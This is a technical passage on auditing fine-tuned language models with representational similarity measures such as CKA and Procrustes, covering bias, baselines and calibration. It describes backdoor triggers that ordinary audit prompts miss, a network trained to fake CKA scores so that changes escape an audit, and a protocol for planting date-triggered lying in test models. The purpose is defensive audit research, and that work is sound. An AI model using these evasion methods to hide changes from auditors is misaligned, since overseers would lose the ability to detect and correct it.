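The weight experiments are good evidence that, in these models, a defence cannot use the main directions of an alignment or safety update to filter out harmful changes and keep useful ones, because useful training overlaps with the update too. For the same reason, an auditor who finds that fine-tuning overlaps with the alignment update cannot conclude that the fine-tuning damaged safety.

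The activation experiment does not establish the claim that safety is not linearly separable. Suppose harmful prompts have a value near 1 on one coordinate, harmless prompts have a value near −1, and both groups vary in the same way on all the others. Their subspaces can be identical, with every principal angle equal to 0, yet a linear probe can separate the groups perfectly. Tsatsos found that probes do separate safe from unsafe prompts well. Centring each group separately would remove the difference in means that such a probe uses. Without centring, any large average activation common to all prompts would increase the overlap between the subspaces.

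A direction that appears only on harmful prompts would be hard to detect from subspace overlap. Overlap weights every retained direction equally, so one distinctive direction among 100 lowers it by at most 0.01. If the direction has little variance, the cutoff may exclude it.

Overlap between weight updates ignores sign, so an update and its exact reversal have an overlap of 1. A common starting point can also increase overlap. The useful and harmful updates both started from the aligned model, while the alignment update started from the base model. *Collaborative and Efficient Fine-tuning* (Magakyan, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in LoRA, which trains two small matrices for each weight matrix. One tends to stay near its initial values, so it would look similar across tasks whatever the model learned. The paper therefore compares only the subspaces determined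 by the other matrix. Related tasks, such as counting letters and counting numbers in a list, then had relatively high overlap, so the measure can detect similar training when the comparison excludes the shared starting point.

Other definitions of a safety subspace have given more positive results. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) defines it as the weight directions to which aligned behaviour is most sensitive, as measured by curvature. Overlap with this subspace distinguished dangerous from safe fine-tuning tasks when training changed all the weights, but was less reliable for LoRA.

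Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected features that differed between safe and unsafe responses and started LoRA training from the corresponding directions. They point out that a mean-difference direction can recover only one dimension of a larger safety subspace. With their method, Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning. This result shows that the chosen directions are a good place to start safety training, but it doesn't show that the model uses them only for safety.

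To show that a subspace is specific to safety, an auditor would have to change the model along it and find that safety changes much more than usefulness, compared with an equally large change in a random subspace. *GCPO* ran a similar test for accuracy and found that adding more of the suspect component to an update reduced accuracy much more than a matched change in a random subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues measured both safety and usefulness, with random subspaces as controls, and their candidate subspaces failed the test.

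## Choosing the inputs, the sample size and the baseline

Every measure described so far starts from two activation matrices, and the auditor's choice of prompts determines their rows. If a difference between the models doesn't appear in their activations on any of those prompts, no choice of invariance can reveal it.

Suppose the auditor in the four-input example had collected only the two deceptive inputs, (10, 1) and (−10, 1). Subtracting each column's mean leaves (10, 0) and (−10, 0). The deception coordinate is now zero for both, so deleting it or multiplying it by five changes nothing, and every measure that centres the data gives a perfect match. For the same reason, a comparison on ordinary prompts misses a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

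Less extreme choices of input also change the score. Klabunde and colleagues describe work showing that similar inputs produce similar representations in early layers, which can make dissimilar models look alike. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) altered 10% of the test images shown to pairs of image networks that differed only in their random initialization. The networks agreed less on the altered images than on the others, so an auditor who uses only typical prompts will tend to see models at their most similar. Researchers can also search for inputs on which models disagree, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) calls "controversial" stimuli.

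Scores from different sets of inputs are therefore not comparable, although rankings are more stable. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), the similarity scores of many pairs of vision models on one dataset had an average correlation of 0.756 with the same pairs' scores on another.

### The vowel study

Researchers usually cannot tell which choice of inputs gives the right answer, because they do not know how a model should arrange those inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in speech. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, place each vowel at a point on a plane. Standard signal processing can recover these points from a recording, so the distances between them provide a reference that does not depend on the models being compared.

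The study covered 15 languages, with 5 to 28 vowel categories each, and 27 representations. For each representation, Khaous and Wisniewski averaged each vowel's activations and computed the distances between vowels. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these distances and those on the formant plane, which is a form of RSA.

| Representation | Median score over 15 languages |
|---|---|
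| The acoustic reference itself | 1.00 |
| Pre-trained speech and audio models | 0.90 |
| Spectral features computed without learning | 0.85 |
| Neural audio codecs | 0.84 |
| Raw formant measurements | 0.76 |
| Untrained networks | 0.50 |
| A model trained only on images | 0.33 |

The main experiment measured how much better a trained speech model matched the reference than spectral features did. It used English, the only language in the sample with 28 categories, and drew 500 random sets of vowels at each of several sizes. With five vowels, the trained model's average advantage was 0.0545. But two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report advantages that differed by 0.146 on average, more than two and a half times the average advantage itself. Excluding sets unlike those found in real languages reduced the spread by only about a fifth.

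Using more vowels barely changed the average advantage, which stayed between 0.054 and 0.059, but it made individual results more reliable. The standard deviation between draws fell from 0.144 with five vowels to 0.023 with twenty.

Other routine decisions affected the results. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 but those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories made poor models look better than they were. In Polish, discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds cut the lead of the spectral features from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had hoped to predict such effects from the mix of vowels that a filter removes, but the correlation was only 0.12, so an auditor has to rerun the comparison to measure them.

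Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. The evidence supports this well for the size of the advantage, but whether it holds for rankings depends on the number of vowels. Among the 16 trained and spectral representations, rankings from two random sets of 14 vowels correlated at 0.84, while RSA and Procrustes rankings on the same English data correlated at 0.64. With five vowels, the correlation between random sets dropped to 0.31, and the choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure.

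### What carries over to language models

The argument applies to any model, although the numbers are specific to vowels. Khaous and Wisniewski distinguish between choosing the inputs and grouping them. Grouping matters only when a row averages several inputs. In the 450-prompt example, each row is one prompt, so the auditor only has to choose which prompts to include, and 450 rows should give steadier results than five. An auditor who compares average activations for five kinds of deception is much closer to the worst case in the vowel study.

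Language models also lack an equivalent of the formant plane. If a score changes when the auditor drops the prompts about financial fraud, the auditor learns that the result is fragile, but not which version is correct. Repeating the comparison while leaving out one type of prompt at a time is still worthwhile, as is publishing the full list of prompts and the exclusion rules. Separate scores for each type also help. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which trained small language models on artificial grammars, calculated CKA separately for full sequences and for sequences from only part of the grammar.

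Prompts for a deception audit should include both deceptive and honest cases, matched as closely as possible in topic, length and format. Otherwise the similarity score may be high because the models represent topic or length similarly, even if they represent deception differently.

### Why small samples inflate CKA

Even a good set of prompts can be too small. Suppose the activations of two models are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, arranged in n rows and d columns. The models have nothing in common, so we would like a score of 0. We can estimate linear CKA, the cosine between K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, in four steps (ignoring the small effect of centring):

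1. Each diagonal entry of K is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, so it averages 0 and its square averages d.
2. In the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the n diagonal terms contribute about nd². The off-diagonal terms average 0.
3. The squared size of each table is about nd² + n(n − 1)d.
4. Dividing gives CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n(n − 1)d) = d / (n + d − 1), or roughly d/(n + d).

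With 4,096 features, two unrelated random matrices score about 0.87 on 600 prompts and 0.90 on 450. Lowering the score to 0.05 would take about 78,000 prompts.

The diagonal causes the problem. With 4,096 coordinates, each prompt's inner product with itself is about 4,096, while its inner products with other prompts typically have a magnitude of about 64. Both tables then look like multiples of the identity matrix, so they resemble each other. The Procrustes distance has the same weakness: for 600 prompts and 4,096 random features, the Procrustes angle is only about 16 degrees, although it would approach 90 degrees with unlimited prompts.

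*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* shows the effect with real data. The researchers compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, and CKA stayed the same when they shuffled the recordings to break their match with the images. The score reflected the general structure of the recordings, not the brain's response to particular images.

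Language models rarely use all their coordinates equally, so their bias is usually smaller than the random-data formula suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling the rows of one matrix:

average shuffled CKA = √(p_X p_Y) / (n − 1)

Here p is the effective dimension, the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal directions. In the four-input example, p is 404² / (400² + 4²), or 1.02, because topic accounts for nearly all the variance. Two layers that each have an effective dimension of 50 would have a shuffled CKA of 0.11 on 450 prompts.

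The effective dimension differs greatly between models. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), some have such extreme activations in their middle layers that one or two directions explain 50% to 90% of the variance, while others need hundreds. One pair of layers can therefore score higher than another just because its variance is more spread out.

### The debiased estimator

The standard correction removes the diagonals. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables with their diagonal entries set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, give the corrected estimate as

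H(K, L) = [ tr(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3))

The first term is the sum of products of matching entries. The other two replace ordinary centring, which would put values back on the diagonal. Debiased CKA is then

H(K, L) / √( H(K, K) × H(L, L) )

This score can range from −1 to 1. Shi and colleagues prove that it averages exactly 0 when the auditor shuffles one model's inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2 / (n(n − 3))) for n inputs. With 450 prompts that is about 0.003, so the auditor can distinguish even a small positive score from no relationship. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports a shuffled control alongside the debiased score, which is good practice. With 25,000 images, the control was at most 0.00054.

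Debiased CKA is still somewhat biased when the models are related. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA or of the squared Procrustes distance can be unbiased. For small samples, they recommend the centred kernel distance, whose square is H(K, K) + H(L, L) − 2H(K, L). The square has an unbiased estimator if the auditor records every coordinate, but the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

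None of these corrections removes CKA's blind spot for low-variance features.

### Five baselines

A debiased score of 0.8 is clearly above chance, but that is not very informative, because nearly all language models have something in common. The right baseline depends on the claim the auditor wants to make.

| Baseline | How to obtain it | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Reorder the rows of one matrix | The models share some response to the prompts |
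| Untrained models | Use the same architectures with random weights | Training produced the similarity |
| Other seeds | Repeat the training from a different random start | The models are as alike as two runs of the same recipe |
| Unrelated models | Use models from other developers | The models share more than language models usually do |
| Harmless fine-tuning | Train the same base model on innocuous data | The suspect fine-tuning changed more than ordinary fine-tuning would |

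Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, show why untrained models are a useful baseline. They compared 44 language and vision models after rotating each pair into alignment. They measured whether the offset between two models was the same for different inputs. Trained models scored 0.87 to 0.96, but untrained networks also scored highly, so a high score on this measure is not by itself evidence of learning. They also measured whether the step from one input to another pointed in the same direction in both models. Untrained networks scored near 0 on this measure, so the positive scores of trained models reflect something they learned.

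A harmless fine-tuning baseline should match the suspect model's training method, number of steps and learning rate. In Tsatsos's data, distillation moved activations much further than some reinforcement learning did, so comparing a distilled suspect with a harmless model trained by reinforcement learning would raise a false alarm.

### Turning a score into a statement

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a way to calibrate any similarity measure against shuffled inputs:

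1. Compute the real score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of one matrix and compute the score again. Repeat this, for example 200 times.
3. Pool the real and shuffled scores, and take their 95th percentile as the threshold τ.
4. Report max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)), assuming the highest possible score is 1.

If the raw CKA is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.875, the calibrated score is 0.025 / 0.125, or 0.2. The p-value is (1 + b) / (1 + N), where N is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles that scored at least as high as the real pairing.

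Shuffling all the prompts together assumes that they are interchangeable. If the prompts fall into groups, the auditor should shuffle within each group. For example, shuffling the safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest separately would test whether two models share anything beyond the distinction between safe and unsafe.

The same p-value formula works with other models as the baseline, but auditors rarely have enough of them. If a suspect model has moved further from its base than each of five harmless fine-tuned models, the p-value is 1/6. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 harmless models. With fewer, it is more honest to report the rank and the individual scores than a p-value.

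A useful statement, with invented figures, might read: "On these 450 prompts, the debiased CKA between models A and B was 0.82. All 200 shuffled scores were below 0.02, but 6 of 15 pairs of unrelated models scored higher than 0.82." A and B would then represent the prompts in similar ways, but no more so than many unrelated pairs of models.

The auditor should also report how much the score varies between samples of prompts. Xiong and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on random resamples of the data. They warn that it becomes unreliable when the distance is close to 0, as it usually is between a lightly fine-tuned model and its base. Scoring several separate sets of prompts is a simple alternative.

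### Why unrelated models look alike

The baseline from unrelated models is often high, and researchers disagree about why. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. The main evidence came from mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which finds the k other inputs closest to each input in each model and computes the share that the two lists have in common. With n inputs, unrelated representations have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), whatever their width.

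Different language models represent text in similar ways. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared 24 models on 2,048 web texts. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared 7 of their 10 nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Shang and colleagues whitened their data, applied a single rotation, and found that the step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 between language models. Whitening makes this comparison more permissive than ordinary Procrustes. High similarity on general text is therefore normal for two language models and is not evidence that they share a mechanism for deception.

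The dispute is mainly about vision and language models, but it affects which measure an auditor should trust. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of such models on 1,024 captioned images. Raw CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability, but calibration reduced this to 0.45. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85 after calibration. They concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods and not on global geometry.

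In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that those neighbourhoods were not very local. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and may have little in common beyond a broad category. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while overlap between models of the same type remained at 0.35 to 0.62. Six language models from different families also agreed closely on fine details. Within image categories, their distances between captions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98.

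In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion. They found that vision and language models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, both locally and across the whole dataset, but much less on the exact distances. Their global measure compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues showed that about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the shared links are weaker evidence of global agreement than they seem.

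Shi and colleagues also question the loss of the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues used the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the threshold for that maximum depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, even if the best real match is between other layers. For three sizes of the first LLaMA model, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. At fixed layers, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four model families tested, so it is still unclear whether global geometry converges.

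Local measures such as neighbour overlap can disagree with global measures such as CKA. If two models separate the same topics but arrange the prompts within each topic differently, CKA can be high while neighbour overlap is low. If one model stretches long distances more than short ones, every neighbour stays the same but CKA falls. Neighbour overlap also depends on the ratio of k (the number of neighbours) to n (the number of prompts), so auditors should compare results only when this ratio is similar.

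Neighbour overlap does not fix CKA's blind spot either. In the four-input example, each input's nearest neighbour is the input with the same topic but the opposite honesty label. Deleting the deception coordinate or multiplying it by five leaves that neighbour unchanged, so with k = 1 the overlap remains perfect. Koepke and colleagues ran RSA separately within each image category. An auditor with enough prompts can do the same within each topic, so that differences between topics no longer dominate the score.

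### Which layers to compare

A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same layers, so the auditor can compare layer 10 with layer 10. For unrelated models, Wolfram and Schein found that layers at a similar relative depth match best, but representations can progress faster in one model than in another. Layer 10 of 32 in Llama (31% depth) matched layer 20 of 42 in Gemma (48% depth). Within Llama, layers 10 and 30 had no neighbours in common for the same text, so choosing the wrong layer can hide a strong similarity.

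If the auditor searches all 1,344 pairs of layers in these two models for the best match, the highest score will be high partly by luck. In the vowel study, this kind of selection accounted for 46% of the trained models' reported advantage over spectral features, which have only one layer to choose from. Gröger and colleagues correct for the search by applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the maximum score each time. This correction works better with debiased CKA, whose baseline is 0 at every layer, because of the problem that Shi and colleagues identified. The auditor can also avoid this problem of selection by choosing the layers with half of the prompts and computing the score on the other half.

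### Which tokens to compare

A model produces an activation vector for every token, and the auditor must choose which ones go into each row. Wolfram and Schein used the last token of each text, Shang and colleagues averaged over all tokens, and Tsatsos averaged over the last eight. The last token's vector can usually draw on the whole text, but it can also reflect how the text ends. In the example above, many of the neighbours that Llama and Gemma shared were articles that ended by inviting readers to follow someone on Twitter.

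Averages should leave out the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that including it gave a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1 for any pair of words, because one early token had enormous activations whatever the text was. Centring does not fully solve this when prompts differ in length. A first token with a value of 8,000 on some coordinate adds 800 to the average of a 10-token prompt but only 400 to that of a 20-token prompt. Prompt length may then cause the largest differences between averages, which would make two unrelated models look similar.

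A few coordinates can also have extreme values at other positions. *LastOPD* (2026), a study of distillation, computed CKA between layers twice, with and without the 1% of coordinates that had the largest average activations. Two models of the same lineage shared 93% of these coordinates. If CKA is high only when these coordinates are included, the models' representations may have little else in common.

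Some researchers give each token its own row, which yields far more rows from the same prompts. Both models must then split text into the same tokens, and models from different developers often don't. Tokens from the same prompt are also related, so 200 texts of 512 tokens provide much less information than 102,400 independent inputs. The debiased estimator assumes independent rows and does not correct for this dependence. For a shuffled baseline, the auditor should swap whole texts of equal length and keep the tokens within each text in order.

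## Testing whether a measure registers changes in behaviour

Even with good prompts and baselines, a measure may not respond to the change an auditor is looking for. The auditor can check this before the audit by making two changes to a model, one known to alter its behaviour and one known not to. A usable measure registers the first (sensitivity) and does not register the second (specificity). The four-input example was a small version of this test, and several popular measures failed it.

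### Random seeds and deleted components

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, introduced this approach for real networks. They mainly studied BERT, a small language model from 2018 whose base version has 12 layers of 768 coordinates each.

For the harmless change, they varied the random seed for pre-training. They assumed that this should matter less than moving to a very different layer. PWCCA, the weighted version of CCA, failed this test because it placed layer 7 of one model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own model. CKA correctly placed the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the same model. Procrustes made this distinction only for layers four or five steps apart.

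For the harmful change, Ding and colleagues deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear probe on what was left to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detectable once it moved the representation further than changing the seed did. The probe was 80% accurate before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

| Measure | Share deleted before detection | Components left | Probe accuracy by then |
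|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

CKA therefore did not detect the deletion until the probe had lost more than half its advantage over guessing. But the thresholds also depend on the baseline. Models trained from different seeds are far apart, so only a large deletion stands out. A fine-tuned model usually stays much closer to its base, so an auditor who uses harmless fine-tuning as the baseline could detect smaller losses with the same measure.

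### Correlating distance with accuracy

Ding and colleagues then replaced the two pass-or-fail tests with a general procedure:

1. Collect representations that differ in known ways, such as seed, layer or number of deleted components.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference.
3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

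The reference has to be accurate because two poor models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, in which case a large distance between them would be correct. The table gives Spearman correlations for BERT models.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
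| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes was close to the best measure in each of the first three rows, while CKA and PWCCA each had a clear weakness. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues describes a similar study of image networks with deleted neurons, in which Procrustes and CKA tracked the loss of function better than CCA-based measures. PWCCA's good result on deleted components therefore does not hold for every kind of damage.

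The third row is the most relevant to safety. It covers 100 models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy was similar on ordinary sentences, but ranged from 0% to nearly 60% on pairs that share words but not meaning, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Ding and colleagues computed the distances from ordinary sentences only, yet these distances partly predicted accuracy on the misleading pairs. The accuracy range also undermines their first test, which assumed that changing the seed is harmless, because it shows that a new seed can change behaviour a great deal. An auditor should test a model's behaviour before treating a change as harmless.

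The correlations almost disappeared when the pre-training seed varied as well. Differences between pre-training runs may have obscured the relevant ones, but accuracy also varied less in these tests, which would weaken any correlation. If pre-training differences are the cause, a model should be easier to compare with its own base than with an unrelated model.

Ding and colleagues offered the last two rows as a challenge for new measures. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combined several layers before making the comparison, which raised the correlation to 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers, both still weak. Their method converts each layer's table of inner products into probabilities of stepping from one input to another. It multiplies the resulting tables for several layers together, then compares the two models' products using CKA. On another benchmark, the best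 choice of layers depended on the behaviour, with widely spaced layers working best for accuracy and the deepest ones for individual predictions. An auditor would have to choose the layers before seeing the result.

### Changing CKA without changing the function

A measure can also respond too strongly. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved what happens to linear CKA when some inputs' activation vectors move away from the rest. If a single vector of average length moves far enough, CKA between the original and altered activations approaches

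√p / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and p is the effective dimension from the previous section. With 450 prompts and an effective dimension of 50, the limit is about 0.016, even though 449 of the prompts have not changed.

The distance required is large but realistic. Suppose the 450 vectors have equal lengths and spread evenly over 50 directions. Moving one vector by 30 times its length, in a new direction, lowers CKA to about 0.09 and raises the Procrustes angle to about 53 degrees. RSA with Spearman correlation barely changes, because the move changes only 449 of the 101,025 distances. Language models can produce outliers of this size, as the first-token activations described earlier show, so an auditor should check vector lengths before computing CKA.

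Such a shift has no effect on the network's output if the next layer's weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues showed something similar with an image classifier's activations on 10,000 pictures. When they moved the activations for one class further from the boundaries between classes, CKA quickly fell to almost 0, although the same linear classifier still sorted both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy.

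They also trained the network itself to produce chosen CKA scores while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. The targets were maps of the similarity between every pair of layers, drawn to look like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot and other objects. The network's maps closely resembled these pictures after training, while accuracy fell from 85.9% to between 85.3% and 85.7%. In a related experiment, they trained the network to make all its layers look similar. The trained network did this by shifting part of a single class away from everything else, as in the theorem, although they had not specified that method.

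Accuracy is an average, so some individual predictions may have changed. Even so, a developer could use the same method to hide a change from an audit that relies on CKA. Davari and colleagues advise particular caution when outsiders don't know how a model was trained, as with many downloadable models.

Noise can also lower CKA. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), adding strong irrelevant noise to a representation with k meaningful directions, measured on n prompts, reduces its CKA with the original to at most about √(k/n). For 10 directions and 450 prompts, this limit is about 0.15.

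CKA has the opposite problem with small changes, which it barely registers. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) proves that the drop in CKA grows only with the square of the change in activations, so halving a small change cuts the drop to about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues give a similar bound, under which a 10% change in the table of inner products lowers CKA by at most 0.02. A score of 0.98 can therefore correspond to a fairly large change. Converting the score to an angle, here 11.5 degrees, makes the change easier to see.

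### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (data about linked items, such as papers that cite each other). Their six tests ask whether a measure can do the following:

- give lower similarity to models that differ more in accuracy
- give lower similarity to models that differ more in their individual predictions
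- separate models that learned correct labels from models that memorised random ones
- separate models by how much they rely on a planted shortcut
- separate models by how much altered data they saw in training
- give lower similarity to layers that are further apart

The shortcut test most closely resembles a safety audit. Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial clue to each training input. The clue always revealed the correct label for one group of models, was random for another, and was right only part of the time for the other groups. Each group had five models. A good measure should give higher similarity scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups, even though the test inputs carry random clues.

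No measure did well everywhere. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. The table shows results for BERT on film reviews. The first column of scores contains correlations, and the other two show how well each measure separated the groups. A perfect separation scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.17 with five groups of five models.

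| Measure | Different predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Procrustes angle | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Procrustes distance, without rescaling | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| RSA | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Soft matching correlation | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

Although CKA ranked first for language overall, it was among the weaker measures at detecting shortcuts in BERT. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64 on that test, whereas CKA, Procrustes and RSA all scored 1.00 on the example image and graph networks. The BERT scores may be lower because the models came from different pre-training runs, whose differences could have hidden the shortcut's effect. Whatever the cause, an auditor of language models cannot rely on a measure's success with image networks.

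The two Procrustes rows differ only in whether the researchers first scaled each representation to the same overall size. Without this step, the score for random labels rose from 0.49 to 0.86. The overall size of the activations evidently carried information about how the models had trained, and a measure that ignores isotropic scaling discards that information. An auditor comparing a model with its fine-tuned version should try Procrustes both with and without the scaling step.

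ReSi compares only the last hidden layer of models trained for classification. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not fully control what the models learned, so two models in the same group may have solved the task differently.

### Behaviour and model families

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) asked whether models with similar representations also behave alike. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of 19 vision models and compared the classifiers' predictions and errors on 20 datasets. They then correlated these behavioural similarities with each measure's scores for the same pairs of models.

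The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.30 for linear regression and 0.22 for CCA. But some of the models were untrained, and untrained models behave very differently from trained ones. Procrustes, CKA and RSA also separated these two groups best, which probably explains part of why their correlations were higher. Bo and colleagues did not test subtler differences between models.

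Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, used a different standard. They sorted 35 vision models into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. A measure did well if it rated models within a family as more similar than models from different families. The main score was d-prime:

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical standard deviation

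| Measure | d-prime | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.926 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.899 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.898 |
| Linear regression | 2.02 | 0.814 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that stricter matching separates model families better. Of the three measures, soft matching is the strictest, followed by Procrustes and then regression. The AUROC scores only partly support this conclusion, because soft matching and Procrustes score almost the same. Wu and colleagues also note that they assumed families should form separate clusters. Models from different families may have learned similar representations, in which case a measure that rates them as similar is correct.

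### High scores without the relevant information

All of these studies compared existing models. Cloos, Li and colleagues (*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, 2024) instead started with random numbers and adjusted them to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. As the score rose, they checked whether a linear classifier could read task information from the artificial data, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

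In one dataset, CKA and ordinary linear regression scored close to their maximum of 1 even though the artificial data still held less task information than the recordings. Some versions of regression with penalised weights and held-out data had the same problem. The optimisation reproduced the highest-variance directions first, and CKA could be close to 1 before the lower-variance directions appeared. With Procrustes, these directions appeared at much lower scores.

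The score needed to recover most of the task information also varied between datasets. With Procrustes rescaled so that 1 is a perfect match, a score of about 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, but another required more than 0.8. An auditor therefore can't take a threshold from a published study and apply it to a new model.

The artificial data did not come from a working network, so the experiment does not show how often trained models reach high scores in this way. But it does show that a high score alone does not prove that two systems share the information of interest. To check whether they do, the auditor can train a probe for the relevant property on both representations.

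### Why the rankings disagree

The studies reward different abilities, so they naturally favour different measures.

| Study | A measure does well if it | Leading measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | tracks differences in accuracy | Procrustes, for consistency |
| Klabunde and colleagues, language models | does well on average over six tests | CKA |
| Bo and colleagues | agrees with similarities in predictions | Procrustes |
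| Wu and colleagues | separates model families | RSA |

How well a measure appears to perform depends on the standard used to judge it. In the study by Bo and colleagues, soft matching separated convolutional networks from transformers better than any other measure, with a d-prime of 1.61. But these architectures hardly differed in behaviour, with even the most discriminating behavioural score reaching only 0.61. Soft matching was responding largely to architectural differences that had little effect on behaviour.

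A measure's ability to distinguish architectures doesn't help detect a dangerous change, because a model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same architecture. It could even be harmful in an audit for shared features, since two models with different architectures might represent deception in the same way.

The measures also respond to different properties of the same data. CKA falls when one model stretches long distances more than short ones, but neighbour overlap does not. Shi and colleagues show that random changes to the distances affect CKA much less, as long as the changes are small compared with the overall spread.

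No measure in common use captures all the information in a representation, and even one that did would not match behaviour perfectly. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they support the same predictions on every task that depends on the input. But representations that support the same predictions can contain different information, because models can discard different irrelevant details. Even with a measure that captured everything, a low similarity score would therefore be weaker evidence of changed behaviour than a high score would be of unchanged behaviour.

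### A calibration protocol

Since no published ranking settles which measure suits a particular audit, auditors need to test the candidates on models like the one they are examining. Ding and colleagues call this kind of test a "counter-audit" and suggest using models with built-in backdoors. ReSi's shortcut test provides a template for planting a behaviour at several strengths. A protocol for a fine-tuning audit could combine the two:

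1. **Plant the behaviour.** Fine-tune copies of the base model to show the behaviour of concern, such as lying whenever a prompt mentions a certain date. Use several seeds, and vary the share of training examples that contain the lie.
2. **Make matched harmless models.** Repeat the training with the same prompts, dates and number of steps, but with honest answers. If the audit should ignore rotations, also rotate some models' residual streams and adjust their weights to compensate.
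3. **Check the behaviour.** Measure how often each model lies on new prompts, with and without the date. Remove planted models that did not learn to lie and harmless ones that did.
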